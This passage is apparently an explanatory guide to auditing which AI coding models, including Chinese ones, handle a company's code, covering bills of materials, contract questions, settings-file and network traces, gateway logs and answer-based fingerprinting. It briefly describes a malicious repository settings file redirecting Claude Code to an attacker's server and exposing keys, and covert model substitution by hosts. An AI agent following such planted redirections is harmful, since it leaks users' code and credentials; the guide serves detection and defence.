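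Many suppliers publish a list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' personal data on the supplier's behalf. Under European data protection law, customers who have given a supplier general permission to use subprocessors can object to changes in the list. The list can help identify the company hosting a model, but it normally omits developers that receive no data. GitHub says it sends no prompts to the original developers of open-weight models, so Copilot's list could be complete and include no Chinese company even if a Chinese model was writing code.

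An AI bill of materials is meant to fill this gap. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, which both began as ways of listing the components in ordinary software. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and an attached model card for details such as the model's architecture, training data and known limitations. It also has a section called "pedigree" for whatever a component was derived from. An entry for Composer 2, based on what Cursor disclosed after the launch, could look like this:

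```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "Anysphere" },
  "name": "Composer 2",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "manufacturer": { "name": "Moonshot AI" },
        "name": "Kimi K2.5"
      }
    ],
    "notes": "Anysphere continued pretraining, then used reinforcement learning."
  }
}
```

The base model belongs under "ancestors". That entry can have ancestors of its own, so a fuller version would also list Kimi-K2-Base as its ancestor. The host belongs in the file's section for outside services.

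Since version 3.0, SPDX has described each model as a separate item and used a "descendantOf" relationship to link a model to the one it was derived from. It can link a model to its training datasets in a similar way. An auditor can work with either format if the supplier fills in the link.

The supplier can leave out the base model. CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component, so if Anysphere deleted the "pedigree" section, the file would still pass an automatic check. The US government's 2021 minimum requirements for software bills of materials cover items such as the supplier, component name, version and dependencies, but have no specific field for a base model. The G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for AI bills of materials in 2025, but a buyer who wants to know the base model should still ask for it explicitly.

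A bill of materials for a hosted model is also difficult to check. With ordinary software, a customer can compare a component's digital fingerprint with the published one. Copilot and Cursor customers never receive the model's weights, so they cannot make this comparison. A digital signature on the bill of materials would show who issued it and that nobody had altered it since, but customers would still have to trust the supplier that the contents were accurate.

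### What to ask in a contract

A contract makes that word more valuable, since a supplier that gives a false answer may have to pay for the consequences. The questions should cover every model that can answer a request, including those for code completion and those that no menu shows:

- What base model did each served model come from, and who trained it at each stage?
- Which company hosts it, and in which countries does that company process prompts?
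- How much notice will you give before you add, replace or retrain a model, even if its name stays the same?
- Which models take over when the chosen one fails, refuses or is overloaded, and do your usage reports name them?
- How long do you keep a record of the model behind each request, and can we export it?
- May we test the models and inspect our own traffic to them?

Some of these terms will be difficult to negotiate. A small customer is unlikely to get a supplier to delay a new model, but it can reasonably ask for notice on the day of the change and a way to switch the model off. The record of past requests should last at least as long as the interval between audits. The contract should state the right to inspect traffic separately, because Anysphere blocked the method that had exposed Composer 2's base model. If the supplier refuses all testing, the customer has to decide whether unverified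 answers are enough for its most sensitive code.

The wording of the first question matters most. Suppose a bank had sent Anysphere a typical questionnaire on the day Composer 2 launched. Asked which model it supplied, Anysphere could have answered "Composer 2". Asked who developed it, the company could have named itself, since by its own account most of the computing power had gone into its own training. Asked whether prompts went to Moonshot, it could have said no, because Fireworks AI hosted the model. Each answer would have been defensible, but the bank would not have known that it was using a Chinese model.

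The contract should therefore define a Chinese model by who trained it or its base model, and require the supplier to trace each model back to the original base model. GitHub's hosting page partly does this for Raptor mini, which it lists under "OpenAI models fine-tuned by Microsoft". This identifies both companies but not which OpenAI model Microsoft fine-tuned.

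## What developers' computers and repositories show

When a developer sets an approved tool to use another company's model, the evidence is in a settings file, shell profile or saved transcript on the developer's computer. Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies transcripts of Claude Code sessions, but not local configurations or records of what the program did with other companies' models, according to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026). An audit therefore has to examine developers' computers, and then the repositories and servers they share.

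### One workstation

The power utility's auditor might start with the laptop of the engineer who works on the protective relays. The auditor can look for six kinds of trace there.

| What to look for | Where the trace lies | How software collects it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | The list of installed applications | Device-management software reports the list | Portable copies that run from an ordinary folder |
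| Editor extensions | A folder for each editor, such as `~/.vscode/extensions` | Scanners read each extension's manifest, which gives its name, publisher and version | Extensions the scanner doesn't recognise as AI products |
| Command-line agents | Program folders, and settings folders such as `~/.claude` | Scanners search for known program names | Renamed programs, and tools that ran without a permanent installation |
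| Browser tools | The extensions and history of each browser profile | Company-managed browsers report their extensions | Private windows, personal profiles and the text a developer pasted |
| Tool servers | `~/.claude.json`, `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, or `.mcp.json` in a project | Scanners read these files | What the server does with the data it receives |
| Local model runners | Running programs, and folders of downloaded weights | Scanners look for programs that are waiting for requests | Runners that are switched off during the scan |

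The list of installed applications is the easiest to get but the least complete, because developers can install extensions and command-line agents in their home folders without administrator rights. The command `code --list-extensions --show-versions` lists VS Code's extensions and their versions. Cursor and Windsurf are derived from VS Code but keep separate extension folders, so the auditor has to check each editor. The scanner in SafeDep's *AI Tools Discovery* identifies AI extensions by comparing their manifests with a curated list, so it can miss new or obscure ones. On a single laptop, the auditor can avoid this by reading the full list of installed extensions.

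SafeDep's scanner also searches for command-line agents by name and runs each one to get its version. The scanner in Cisco's *AI Discovery* runs only programs in trusted folders and records that others are present, a sensible precaution with unknown software.

Tool servers connect an agent to other systems. Developers usually call them MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol they use. The security company StepSecurity gives the example of a server that lets Cursor's agent reach a ticketing system. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, describes each server as a third party with access to the developer's conversation. A tool server can also call a model of its own, so an agent running on Claude could pass the utility's code to a Chinese model that doesn't appear in the agent's settings.

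Browser use is probably the hardest to reconstruct. If the engineer pastes a function into DeepSeek's chat page, her browser history shows the visit but not the function.

### The address and the model name

Claude Code and many other coding agents can also run on Chinese models, so finding Claude Code on a developer's laptop doesn't establish that Claude wrote anything.

Zhipu's Z.ai guide *Claude Code* offers a script for Mac and Linux computers that edits `~/.claude/settings.json`. The script sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to `api.z.ai/api/anthropic`, puts a Z.ai key in `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` and extends the time limit for a request to 50 minutes. The guide also offers a helper that runs through npx, which downloads and starts a program without permanently installing it, so the program that changed the settings may no longer be among the computer's installed tools.

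The script doesn't write a model name, so an auditor who searched the settings for "glm" would find nothing. Claude Code still requests Opus or Sonnet, but Z.ai uses one of Zhipu's GLM models to respond. The address therefore matters more than the model name. The guide's manual instructions, however, explicitly assign GLM-5.2 to Claude Code's Opus and Sonnet options and GLM-4.7 to Haiku. Claude Code also uses the Haiku option for background tasks, so one session can involve two Chinese models.

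Anthropic's *Environment variables* and Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* describe the places where these settings can be:

| Place | Whom it affects |
|---|---|
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | One user, in every project |
| `.claude/settings.json` in a repository | Everyone who works on the project |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` in a repository folder | One user, in that project |
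| Managed settings | Everyone to whom the company distributes them |
| A shell profile such as `~/.zshrc`, or Windows user variables | One user's new terminal sessions |
| `claudeCode.environmentVariables` in VS Code's user settings | The Claude Code extension |
| The `env` block of a GitHub Actions workflow | Claude Code on a build server |

In each place, the auditor should read `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` and the variables that assign models to the Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable options. Cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock have separate address variables. The `modelOverrides` setting replaces one model identifier with another when Claude Code sends a request. The name in the model menu is weak evidence of which model is in use, because users can set the menu's labels.

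If a setting has different values in two places, a settings file overrides the shell, and managed settings override the user's and the project's files. For the model, however, `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` overrides the `model` setting, and a choice on the command line overrides both.

Some redirections leave nothing in any settings file. longform.social's *Using z.ai with Claude Code for Cheaper* defines a command, `claude-zai`, that starts Claude Code with Z.ai's address for one session, while plain `claude` still uses Anthropic. The command is written for the fish shell. Cisco's scanner can search shell histories for AI programs, but its documentation mentions only the history files of bash and zsh, two more common shells. To find the command, an auditor would need to search the fish configuration too.

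The engineer can check for a custom address by typing `/status` in Claude Code, which displays an "Anthropic base URL" line if the session has one. She should repeat this in each terminal and editor she uses, because an address set in one terminal doesn't reach an editor she opens from the desktop.

A custom address doesn't prove that a developer is using a Chinese model. Stanford University, for example, tells its users to set the same variable to the university's own gateway. An address on the laptop may lead to a local model or to a program that forwards requests elsewhere. To learn which model handles the requests, the auditor has to ask whoever runs the gateway or inspect the forwarding program.

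A repository can also redirect requests. Until January 2026, a malicious project could include a settings file with an attacker's address, and Claude Code would send requests there before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these requests could expose the user's access key and that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65. A user of a fixed version who accepts the trust prompt may still be redirected, because the flaw concerned requests sent before the prompt. The auditor should look for older versions of Claude Code and for addresses in shared project files.

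According to Anthropic, companies can restrict which services Claude Code uses by listing the permitted ones under `allowedProviders` in managed settings, and the program won't start on any other. The setting requires version 2.1.285 or later, so the auditor should check the installed version as well as the policy.

### A fleet

Endpoint-security software can do the first check across several hundred laptops. According to Microsoft, a preview feature in Defender discovers more than 20 types of local AI agent on managed Windows and Mac computers, and can show each agent's configured tool servers and whether it acts without asking for approval. Microsoft's list of supported products includes Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Cursor and Windsurf, but not Zhipu's ZCode.

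Defender counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once, so if an engineer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer, the inventory has one entry for it. If a local settings file in one of those folders pointed to Z.ai, the auditor couldn't tell from the number of entries. SafeDep's scanner reports each configuration separately, so its list is longer but shows such differences.

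The more serious gap is that Cisco and SafeDep record the names of environment variables but never their values. Their reports can show that `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` is set on a laptop, but not whether it points to Stanford's gateway or to Z.ai. This caution is reasonable because the neighbouring variable usually contains a key, but it omits the value the auditor needs most.

The utility can fill this gap with a short script that its device-management software runs on every laptop. The script should read the places in the table above and return only the model names, whether a key is present, and the host name from each address, because some people put a password or key in the rest of the address. Other agents need their own entries. For example, OpenAI's Codex keeps its addresses in `~/.codex/config.toml`, and OpenCode uses `opencode.json`.

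The auditor can then sort the results by host. Most will probably point to Anthropic's address or the audited company's gateway. Known Chinese services, such as `api.deepseek.com` and `api.z.ai`, need immediate attention, and somebody has to identify any other hosts.

A single scan shows only what is on a computer that day. Cisco's continuous scanner marks each item as new, changed or gone and records when it was first and last detected, but it is off by default and can't recover the history from before the company turned it on. Even a continuous inventory doesn't show whether anyone used a tool. Elastic recommends adding hooks, which can record each session, command and file edit. These records would show whether the engineer used Cursor on the relay software or only installed it.

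### Repositories, build servers and contractors

Repositories contain traces that a laptop scan can miss. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, lists files that give agents standing instructions, including `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursorrules`, `.windsurfrules`, `.aider.conf.yml` and `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. These files suggest that somebody prepared the project for a particular tool, and the version history shows who added each file and when. But a developer may have copied `CLAUDE.md` from a template and never run Claude Code. `AGENTS.md`, which OWASP also lists, is less specific because several tools read it.

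The auditor should search the history of every branch as well as its current files for the names of address variables and known Chinese hosts, since a developer may have committed a redirection and later deleted it. The search should cover source code as well as settings files, because programs that start Claude Code through Anthropic's development kit can set the address in their own code. The search won't find `.claude/settings.local.json` in most repositories, because Claude Code normally tells Git to ignore that file.

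Build servers need a separate check because agents can review or change code there without using a developer's laptop. In GitHub Actions, the workflow file may give the address the agent sends requests to, or it may refer to a variable whose value the auditor has to look up in GitHub's settings. The machine that ran the job is often deleted afterwards, so the workflow file and the job's log are the main evidence.

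Software that scans a laptop may also fail to detect what is inside development containers, which package a project's tools in an isolated environment. OWASP recommends these containers because they limit the damage an agent can do. The file `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json` can list editor extensions and environment variables, and the container's build file can install agents. These files show what each new container starts with, but not what a developer later adds by hand. Those additions may be lost when she rebuilds the container, so the auditor should also run the inventory script inside the containers that are still in use.

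Many cloud workspaces use the same container files, so the auditor can check them the same way. Claude Code's web and Slack versions are simpler to audit because, according to Anthropic's gateway guide, they always use Anthropic's service and ignore a custom address.

The utility may have no right to scan a contractor's own computer. It could ask the contractor to run the script and sign the results, but a contractor who wanted to hide a tool could use another computer. For the relay software, it would be safer to require contractors to work in a cloud workspace that the utility controls. Even then, a contractor could copy code out by hand, and nothing in the workspace would show which model had worked on it.

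### Downloaded weights

Many useful models fit on a laptop, though the largest don't. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or between 15 and 20 gigabytes at roughly four bits. A search for files larger than one gigabyte will therefore find most local coding models, whatever their names. Common locations are `~/.ollama/models` for the runner Ollama, `~/.lmstudio/models` for LM Studio, and `~/.cache/huggingface/hub` for downloads from Hugging Face. The Hugging Face folder names usually include the developer and the model.

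An auditor can next read the file's metadata. Files in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, begin with labelled fields for the model's architecture and often its name and base model. Models in other formats usually come with a `config.json` file. These fields are helpful if the file's creator filled them in honestly, but anyone can change them.

The architecture field is particularly easy to misread because it describes a model's design, not who trained it. Kimi K2's configuration lists DeepSeek V3's architecture, so a search that relied on this field would attribute Moonshot's model to DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained some of its smaller R1 models from Meta's Llama, and their files list the Llama architecture, so an auditor who relied on the field would classify these Chinese models as American.

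A matching cryptographic hash is firmer evidence. The usual method, SHA-256, turns the contents of a file into a string of 64 characters. Identical files always produce the same string, and different files practically never do. Hugging Face shows this hash for large files, so the auditor can compute the hash of the file on the laptop and compare the two. Ollama uses the hash as the file's name. A match shows that the file is an exact copy of the published one, even if somebody has renamed it.

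A mismatch establishes very little, because any change to a file changes its hash, even correcting a spelling mistake in the metadata. Suppose the engineer downloads a Qwen model and converts it to four bits per parameter. The conversion rounds billions of weights, perhaps changing 0.0314 to 0.03. The converted model will write much the same code as the original, but its hash will be completely different. Further training changes the hash too, because it changes the weights. The auditor should therefore collect hashes of popular converted copies as well as of the developer's own files.

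If nothing matches, a specialist can compare the models' weights. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a retrained copy tends to stay much closer to its base model than to an unrelated model of the same design. The specialist needs copies of the likely base models, and a supplier could make the comparison harder by rearranging the weights. If the model is one forgotten file on a test laptop, it may be better to delete it than to investigate further, but the auditor should first record its name, hash and dates.

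Some retrained models consist of a base model and an adapter, a much smaller file that contains only the changes. An adapter may be smaller than the one-gigabyte limit, so the auditor should also search for `adapter_config.json`, which normally contains the base model's name.

### A sample record

Suppose the script finds Z.ai's address on the engineer's laptop. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
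|---|---|---|
| Tool | Claude Code | Program in the user's home folder |
| Version | 2.1.314 | `claude --version` |
| Configured address | `api.z.ai` | `~/.claude/settings.json` |
| Configured model | `glm-5.2[1m]` for Opus and Sonnet, `glm-4.7` for Haiku | The same file |
| User and device | Engineer 17, laptop 231 | Device-management software |
| Repositories reached | `relay-settings`, `sensor-checks` | Folder names in saved transcripts |
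| Date seen | December 3, 2026 | Date of the scan |
| Earlier dates | Settings file last changed October 21; oldest transcript November 6 | File dates |
| Key | Present; value not copied | The settings file |
| Served model | Not yet established | |

This is good evidence that Claude Code would have sent the engineer's requests to Z.ai on December 3 if she started it normally. It doesn't establish when somebody added the address. That could have happened on October 21 or much earlier, because Claude Code also writes unrelated preferences to the same file.

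Each answer in the transcripts normally includes the model name that the service returned. If the answers from November 6 onwards name GLM models, the engineer almost certainly used Z.ai during that period. But Claude Code deletes command-line transcripts after 30 days by default, so the absence of transcripts from before November means little. The auditor should copy the relevant dates and model names promptly, and ask the company to lengthen the retention period if it expects to need transcripts again.

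"Repositories reached" may also be incomplete, because the folder name shows where the engineer started Claude Code, and the agent may have read files elsewhere on the laptop. A session in `relay-settings` doesn't prove that any generated code is still in the relay software.

The last field should stay empty until network records or tests of the model show what Z.ai's servers ran. Writing "GLM-5.2" there would record a setting as if it were a confirmed fact.

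### Secrets and privacy

The file that contains the address often contains the key too, so the auditor should not copy the whole file into a report or take a screenshot of it. SafeDep's scanner removes command-line values that look like tokens or passwords, and the utility's own script can avoid collecting them.

The owner of a key found in a repository should quickly revoke it and create a new one. Deleting the line from the current file leaves the old key in the repository's history. Anthropic warns users not to put credentials in the shared project settings file, because everyone who clones the repository gets a copy. The security company GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP tool servers in 2025, according to its *AI agents and MCP inventory*.

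Audits should also protect employees' privacy. Shell and browser histories can reveal a job search or a medical appointment, and transcripts contain whatever the engineer typed. For most audits, the auditor needs only the dates, folders and model names from the transcripts, and can skip browser history unless there is a specific reason to check it. Cisco leaves its broader scans off by default and advises customers to consult their privacy team before turning them on. In the European Union, data protection law requires employers to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. In Germany, if the company has a works council, the council also has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees.

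The utility should tell its developers what it will collect, who will see it and when it will delete it. Before the first scan, it would also help to ask them which tools they use and promise not to punish honest answers. Some will have chosen Z.ai because it was cheaper, without knowing of any rule against it. If the utility disciplines them, their colleagues may move the same work to personal computers that it cannot examine.

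## What network logs, gateways and bills show

The settings file on the engineer's laptop shows where Claude Code should send its requests, and network records can show whether it sent them there. Most of these records identify the server but not the model, because the model's name is in the encrypted body of the request. Only a system that decrypts the request can read the name: a decrypting proxy, a gateway, the tool maker's servers or the model's host.

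### From the server's address to the model's name

Before Claude Code can contact `api.z.ai`, the laptop has to look up that name's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). A company that runs its own DNS server can log each lookup with the time and the device. The log is good evidence of which services a laptop tried to reach, but a poor measure of how much it used them. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ran test agents that each kept one connection open and never looked up the name again, although the stored answers expired within five minutes. One lookup can therefore be followed by an hour of work or a single failed login.

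When the program opens an encrypted connection, its first message normally includes the server's name in plain text. A firewall can log this name and the amount of data sent each way. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name, but according to *RFC 9849*, the DNS lookup or the server's IP address may still reveal it. An IP address identifies a service only if no other service shares it. Anthropic has a range of addresses reserved for its API, but many other services use networks that deliver unrelated websites from the same addresses.

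The amount of data sent can matter as much as the destination. Searching the logs for the addresses of model services could have missed ZCode's uploads to Alibaba's cloud storage, while a list of the largest uploads might have caught them. ZCode encrypted the archives before sending them, so even a decrypting proxy would have shown only their size and destination.

Researchers can also identify models from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, did so with 97.7 percent accuracy, but under favourable conditions. They ran ten small models on their own server and trained the classifier on examples from all ten. In a separate test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93 to 70 percent. The classifier could also tell Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from a model that others had trained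 from it, but an auditor tracing a model's origin needs to see what the two have in common.

A decrypting proxy can log the requested model directly, along with the tool's description of itself. The company installs its own certificate on its laptops, and the proxy decrypts each request, reads it and sends it on through a second encrypted connection. The proxy can also read the source code and any passwords in the prompt, so the company should configure it to keep only the model name, host, user and time.

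How well a proxy can decrypt traffic depends on the tool. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot both support corporate proxies and custom certificates. However, Anthropic's *Network proxy* describes connections from one version of its desktop app that don't use the proxy. Cursor's *Network Configuration* recommends switching off decryption for Cursor's addresses because it often causes timeouts and errors. Cursor also uses certificate pinning for what it calls critical services, meaning that the program accepts only the certificate it expects and rejects the proxy's. An auditor can check whether the company decrypts Cursor's traffic by connecting to `api2.cursor.sh` and looking at who issued the certificate. The issuer should be Amazon, so a certificate issued by the proxy's supplier shows that decryption is on.

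### A gateway's log entry

A company's own gateway is usually a better source than a decrypting proxy, because tools send their requests to it deliberately. LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking* documents the log of a gateway that companies can run on their own servers. Suppose the power utility has set up two routes on such a gateway: `code-main`, which leads to Claude, and `code-backup`, which leads to Kimi K3 at Fireworks AI. Claude is overloaded, and the gateway sends the engineer's request to the backup. The main fields of the entry might look like this:

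| Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `startTime` | December 3, 14:02 UTC | When the request began |
| `user_api_key_alias` | `engineer-17` | Whose gateway key the tool used |
| `requester_ip_address` | `10.20.4.31` | The network address the request came from |
| `request_tags` | `claude-cli/2.1.314` | The tool, as it described itself |
| `original_model_group` | `code-main` | The requested model |
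| `model_group` | `code-backup` | The route that served the request |
| `model` | `fireworks_ai/kimi-k3` | The model behind that route |
| `api_base` | `https://api.fireworks.ai/inference/v1` | The provider's address |
| `attempted_fallbacks` | 1 | How many times the gateway switched routes |
| `total_tokens` | 48,210 | The length of the prompt and answer |
| `spend` | $0 | The cost, as the gateway calculated it |
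| `model` in the response | `code-main` | The returned name |

The returned model name is the least reliable part of this record. According to LiteLLM's *Response Headers*, the gateway often rewrites it to match the name the tool requested. Claude Code's transcript on the laptop could therefore list `code-main` as the model for code that Kimi wrote. Transcripts are weaker evidence at any company with a gateway, so the auditor should rely on the gateway's record of the route and provider.

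The zero cost is misleading too. If nobody has entered a price for a new model, the gateway logs its requests at $0 and adds a warning elsewhere. An auditor who sorted models by cost would find Kimi at the bottom of the list, even if the engineers had used it heavily.

The documentation also describes the `model` field in two ways. *Spend Tracking* describes it as the underlying model that handled the call, but LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* describes it as the name sent in the request. LiteLLM recommends testing one direct request and one forced fallback before building reports. These tests would also show what the field contains on the company's own gateway.

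One task can produce several log entries because the gateway logs each attempt separately, so the failed call to Claude can have its own entry. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) captured the requests of five coding agents and found that some also send the prompt to a helper model first. One prompt from the engineer can therefore leave several model names in the log, and the auditor shouldn't assume that all of those models wrote code.

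Even a complete log entry shows only which model the gateway requested. Studies cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) report that commercial gateways further along the route sometimes switch models silently. Only tests of the answers can detect such a switch.

### Cloud audit logs and bills

If the utility calls models through its own account with a large cloud company, the cloud's audit log may show which models it used. Amazon's CloudTrail records the model identifier, caller and time for calls to models on Amazon's Bedrock service, but not the prompt. On Microsoft's Azure, programs call a "deployment" by a name the customer chose. A deployment called `relay-helper` could use any model, so the auditor has to look up its current and any earlier settings. Azure keeps detailed request logs only if somebody has turned them on.

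The connection log is little help in identifying the model. Canale and Soulis note that cloud companies resell models under the customer's own subdomain, so the address may contain the utility's name and nothing about the model.

Bills mostly show who was paid. A cloud invoice may have a separate line for each model, while an invoice for a coding tool usually lists licences. An expense claim for $20 of OpenRouter credit shows that an employee bought access to hundreds of models, but not which ones she used or when. The claim is still worth following up because it can reveal an account that no administrator knew about. Free accounts, downloaded models and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves do not appear in the finance department's records.

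### Three requests in the same logs

The table lists what these records show for three requests. In the first, Claude Code sends a request directly to DeepSeek. In the second, an agent calls Kimi K3 at Fireworks AI. In the third, the engineer uses Cursor with Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi K2.5.

| Record | Claude Code to DeepSeek | Kimi K3 at Fireworks AI | Composer 2.5 in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
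| DNS lookup | `api.deepseek.com` | `api.fireworks.ai` | `api5.cursor.sh` |
| Server name in the connection | The same, unless encrypted | The same, unless encrypted | The same, unless encrypted |
| Decrypting proxy | The requested name, which may be a Claude model | Kimi's identifier | At most, the name Cursor sends |
| Company's own gateway | DeepSeek's address and the requested name, if the request went through it | Kimi's identifier, the host and any fallback, if the request went through it | Normally nothing |
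| Cloud audit log | Nothing | Kimi's identifier, if the company called it through its own cloud account | Nothing |
| Invoice or expense claim | DeepSeek | Fireworks AI or the cloud company | Cursor |

The address alone identifies DeepSeek as the recipient, but a proxy report sorted by model name could count the request as Claude. The report therefore needs a column for the host.

When a tool uses the Chinese model Kimi K3 through Fireworks AI, its requests go to the address of an American company that hosts many developers' models. A firewall rule against Chinese services would let those requests through, so the auditor has to see their contents or the gateway's log to find Kimi.

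With Cursor, the laptop contacts only Cursor's servers, which pass the request to the model's host outside the utility's network. The utility can tell from the server addresses which feature the engineer used, but not which model. Cursor lists `api5.cursor.sh` for agent requests, `api3.cursor.sh` for completions and `repo42.cursor.sh` for searching the codebase. Cursor advises customers against routing its model traffic through their own gateways, and its cloud agents run entirely on its own infrastructure. The utility therefore has to rely on Cursor's disclosures to identify the base model.

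Copilot also forwards requests from its own servers, but some of its traffic is easier to inspect. Coder's *GitHub Copilot* explains how to send the command-line version's traffic through a company's gateway proxy. Each computer needs a proxy setting and a trusted certificate.

### Finding tools that bypass the gateway

If all approved agents have to use the gateway, the gateway's server should be the only machine in the company that contacts model services directly. Any laptop that appears in the connection log as connecting directly to DeepSeek, Fireworks AI or Anthropic has bypassed the gateway. Cursor and Copilot need an exception because they have their own servers.

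This search needs a list of addresses. Canale and Soulis published one with 184 entries. It includes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's model service, as well as 25 resellers of many models and seven relays, which offer another company's service under a different name. No list is complete, and in one of their tests the detector missed an agent that was using an unlisted relay. Suppliers' own lists can have gaps too. The forum post *Cursor connects to multiple undocumented domains* reported connections to three hosts that Cursor's settings page didn't mention.

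The network log doesn't show which program made a connection, so the auditor needs the workstation inventory as well. The join takes four steps:

1. Match network addresses to laptops with the logs of the systems that assign addresses, because a laptop's address can change from day to day.
2. Match laptops to people, and people to their gateway keys.
3. For each person and tool in the inventory, look for gateway entries with that tool's name in the same period.
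4. Where there are none, search the connection log for direct contact with a model service.

Elastic's *LiteLLM Integration* can export the gateway's usage records to a log-search system, where the auditor can run these comparisons together.

Suppose the inventory lists Claude Code on laptop 231, the gateway has no entries from the engineer's key, and the connection log shows 40 connections to `api.z.ai` between November 10 and December 3. Together with the same address in her settings file, these records are strong evidence that Claude Code sent her work to Zhipu between those dates. Even if the gateway had entries from her key, she could also have connected directly, so the auditor should search for direct connections from every laptop, including those in the gateway's log.

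Laptop scans and network logs each fill gaps in the other. Canale and Soulis scanned a laptop 40 times while an agent called its model every ten seconds, and their detector detected the agent in only 15 scans. It also missed an agent running inside a Linux environment on a Windows laptop. A continuous connection log could have recorded traffic from both agents.

### Licences, installations and accounts

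The same matching by person shows who uses a tool without a company licence. Suppose the utility pays for 200 Copilot Business licences and finds Copilot on 220 laptops. In November, it sees 189 employees' accounts on laptops that contacted Copilot's servers. The totals suggest 20 surplus installations and 11 idle licences, but matching the records gives a different picture:

| Licence | Installed | Seen in traffic | People | Likely explanation |
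|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 150 | Normal use |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 | Not used, or used only outside the company's network |
| Yes | No | Yes | 6 | Copilot on GitHub's website, or an editor the scan missed |
| Yes | No | No | 24 | Unassigned or unused licences |
| No | Yes | Yes | 28 | Personal Copilot accounts |
| No | Yes | No | 22 | Copilot came with the editor, and nobody has used it on the network |
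| No | No | Yes | 5 | Personal accounts on computers missing from the inventory |

The most important finding is that 33 people (the 28 and the 5) contacted Copilot without a company licence. This doesn't prove that they wrote company code with it, because an editor may contact Copilot's servers when it starts. The server's name can identify the type of plan. GitHub uses addresses ending in `individual.githubcopilot.com` for personal plans and `business.githubcopilot.com` for Copilot Business, and lets companies block the personal ones. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its list of addresses, also includes general addresses that work with any plan, so contact with those doesn't identify the plan.

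The utility's model settings don't apply to personal accounts, and the host can differ too. The 150 people in the first row need the same check because an employee with a licence can also sign in with a personal account.

The utility may be paying for unused licences, since 44 licence holders don't appear in the traffic. Before cancelling their licences, it should compare their names with GitHub's usage report, which includes work done from home. If the report shows heavy use by the 20 people with Copilot installed, the network log is missing some Copilot use, and the auditor should expect it to miss other tools as well.

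### Where these records stop

Some security software sends a laptop's traffic through the company's proxy even when the laptop is at home. Cursor's *Configure TLS-inspecting proxies* describes this software as using a separate profile for home networks, with its own exceptions. The auditor should read both the office and home profiles, since a company may decrypt traffic in the office but leave it encrypted at home. An employee's own computer does not appear in any of these logs unless it connects to the company's systems.

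Personal accounts are harder to spot with most services than with Copilot. For example, DeepSeek requests go to `api.deepseek.com` whether the tool uses a company key or a personal one, and only the contents of the request show which key it used.

A model running on a laptop sends no requests over the network, so its download may be the only trace in the network logs. Coding models are large files, so a transfer of several gigabytes from Hugging Face is a good reason to check the laptop's model folders. The transfer could also have been a dataset, and a model copied from a colleague's USB stick would not show up in the logs at all.

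The control network at a substation often has no internet connection, so its logs will contain no requests to outside models even if engineers used one to write the software running there. Engineers usually write relay code on an office laptop, then carry it across or load it through a controlled transfer point. The auditor should get the author and date of each transferred version from the repository and search the office network's records for that period. The auditor should also check the transfer log for model weights, since somebody could have carried them across and run the model inside the isolated network.

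## Identifying a model from its answers

The served model field in the record from the engineer's laptop is still empty, because neither her settings nor the connection log establishes which model answered. An auditor can try to identify the model by sending it questions, which requires no access to the host's computers.

A model's answer to "Which model are you?" is weak evidence of its identity because a hidden instruction can change the answer. Coding tools send hidden instructions with every request, and these can include a name for the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", and the models then gave their true identity much less often. Without a false name, the models usually gave their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5 percent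 of questions about details such as their size.

Some models name the wrong developer without being told to. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) mentions locally run GLM models that called themselves Claude. An auditor who relied on that answer would have recorded a Chinese model as American.

However, a false name seems to have little effect on a model's factual knowledge. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 15 models they were Claude Opus 4.6, and each still gave its usual answers to a set of factual questions. Better tests therefore look for patterns in a model's answers, a method researchers call fingerprinting. Researchers also fingerprint coding agents from the pull requests those agents open, but the tests described here concern the model behind the agent.

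### The problem as a statistical test

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one answer rarely identifies a model. What differs between models is how likely each answer is. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y|x) be the same probability for the endpoint, the address that receives the customer's requests. The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses:

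- H₀: Q(y|x) = P(y|x) for all the prompts in question, so the endpoint serves the claimed model.
- H₁: Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x) for at least some prompts, which points to model substitution, meaning that the endpoint serves a different model from the one the customer was told about.

A false alarm means rejecting H₀ when the supplier is honest, and a miss means failing to reject it when the supplier has switched models. The auditor usually fixes the false-alarm rate at 1 or 5 percent, then sends enough prompts to make a miss unlikely. Passing the test means only that the auditor found too little difference to reject H₀.

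To estimate P, the auditor needs a reference, either the developer's own service or a trusted copy of the weights. If only one supplier offers a model, as with Cursor's Composer 2, there is no independent reference, so the auditor can detect a change over time but cannot check the original claim.

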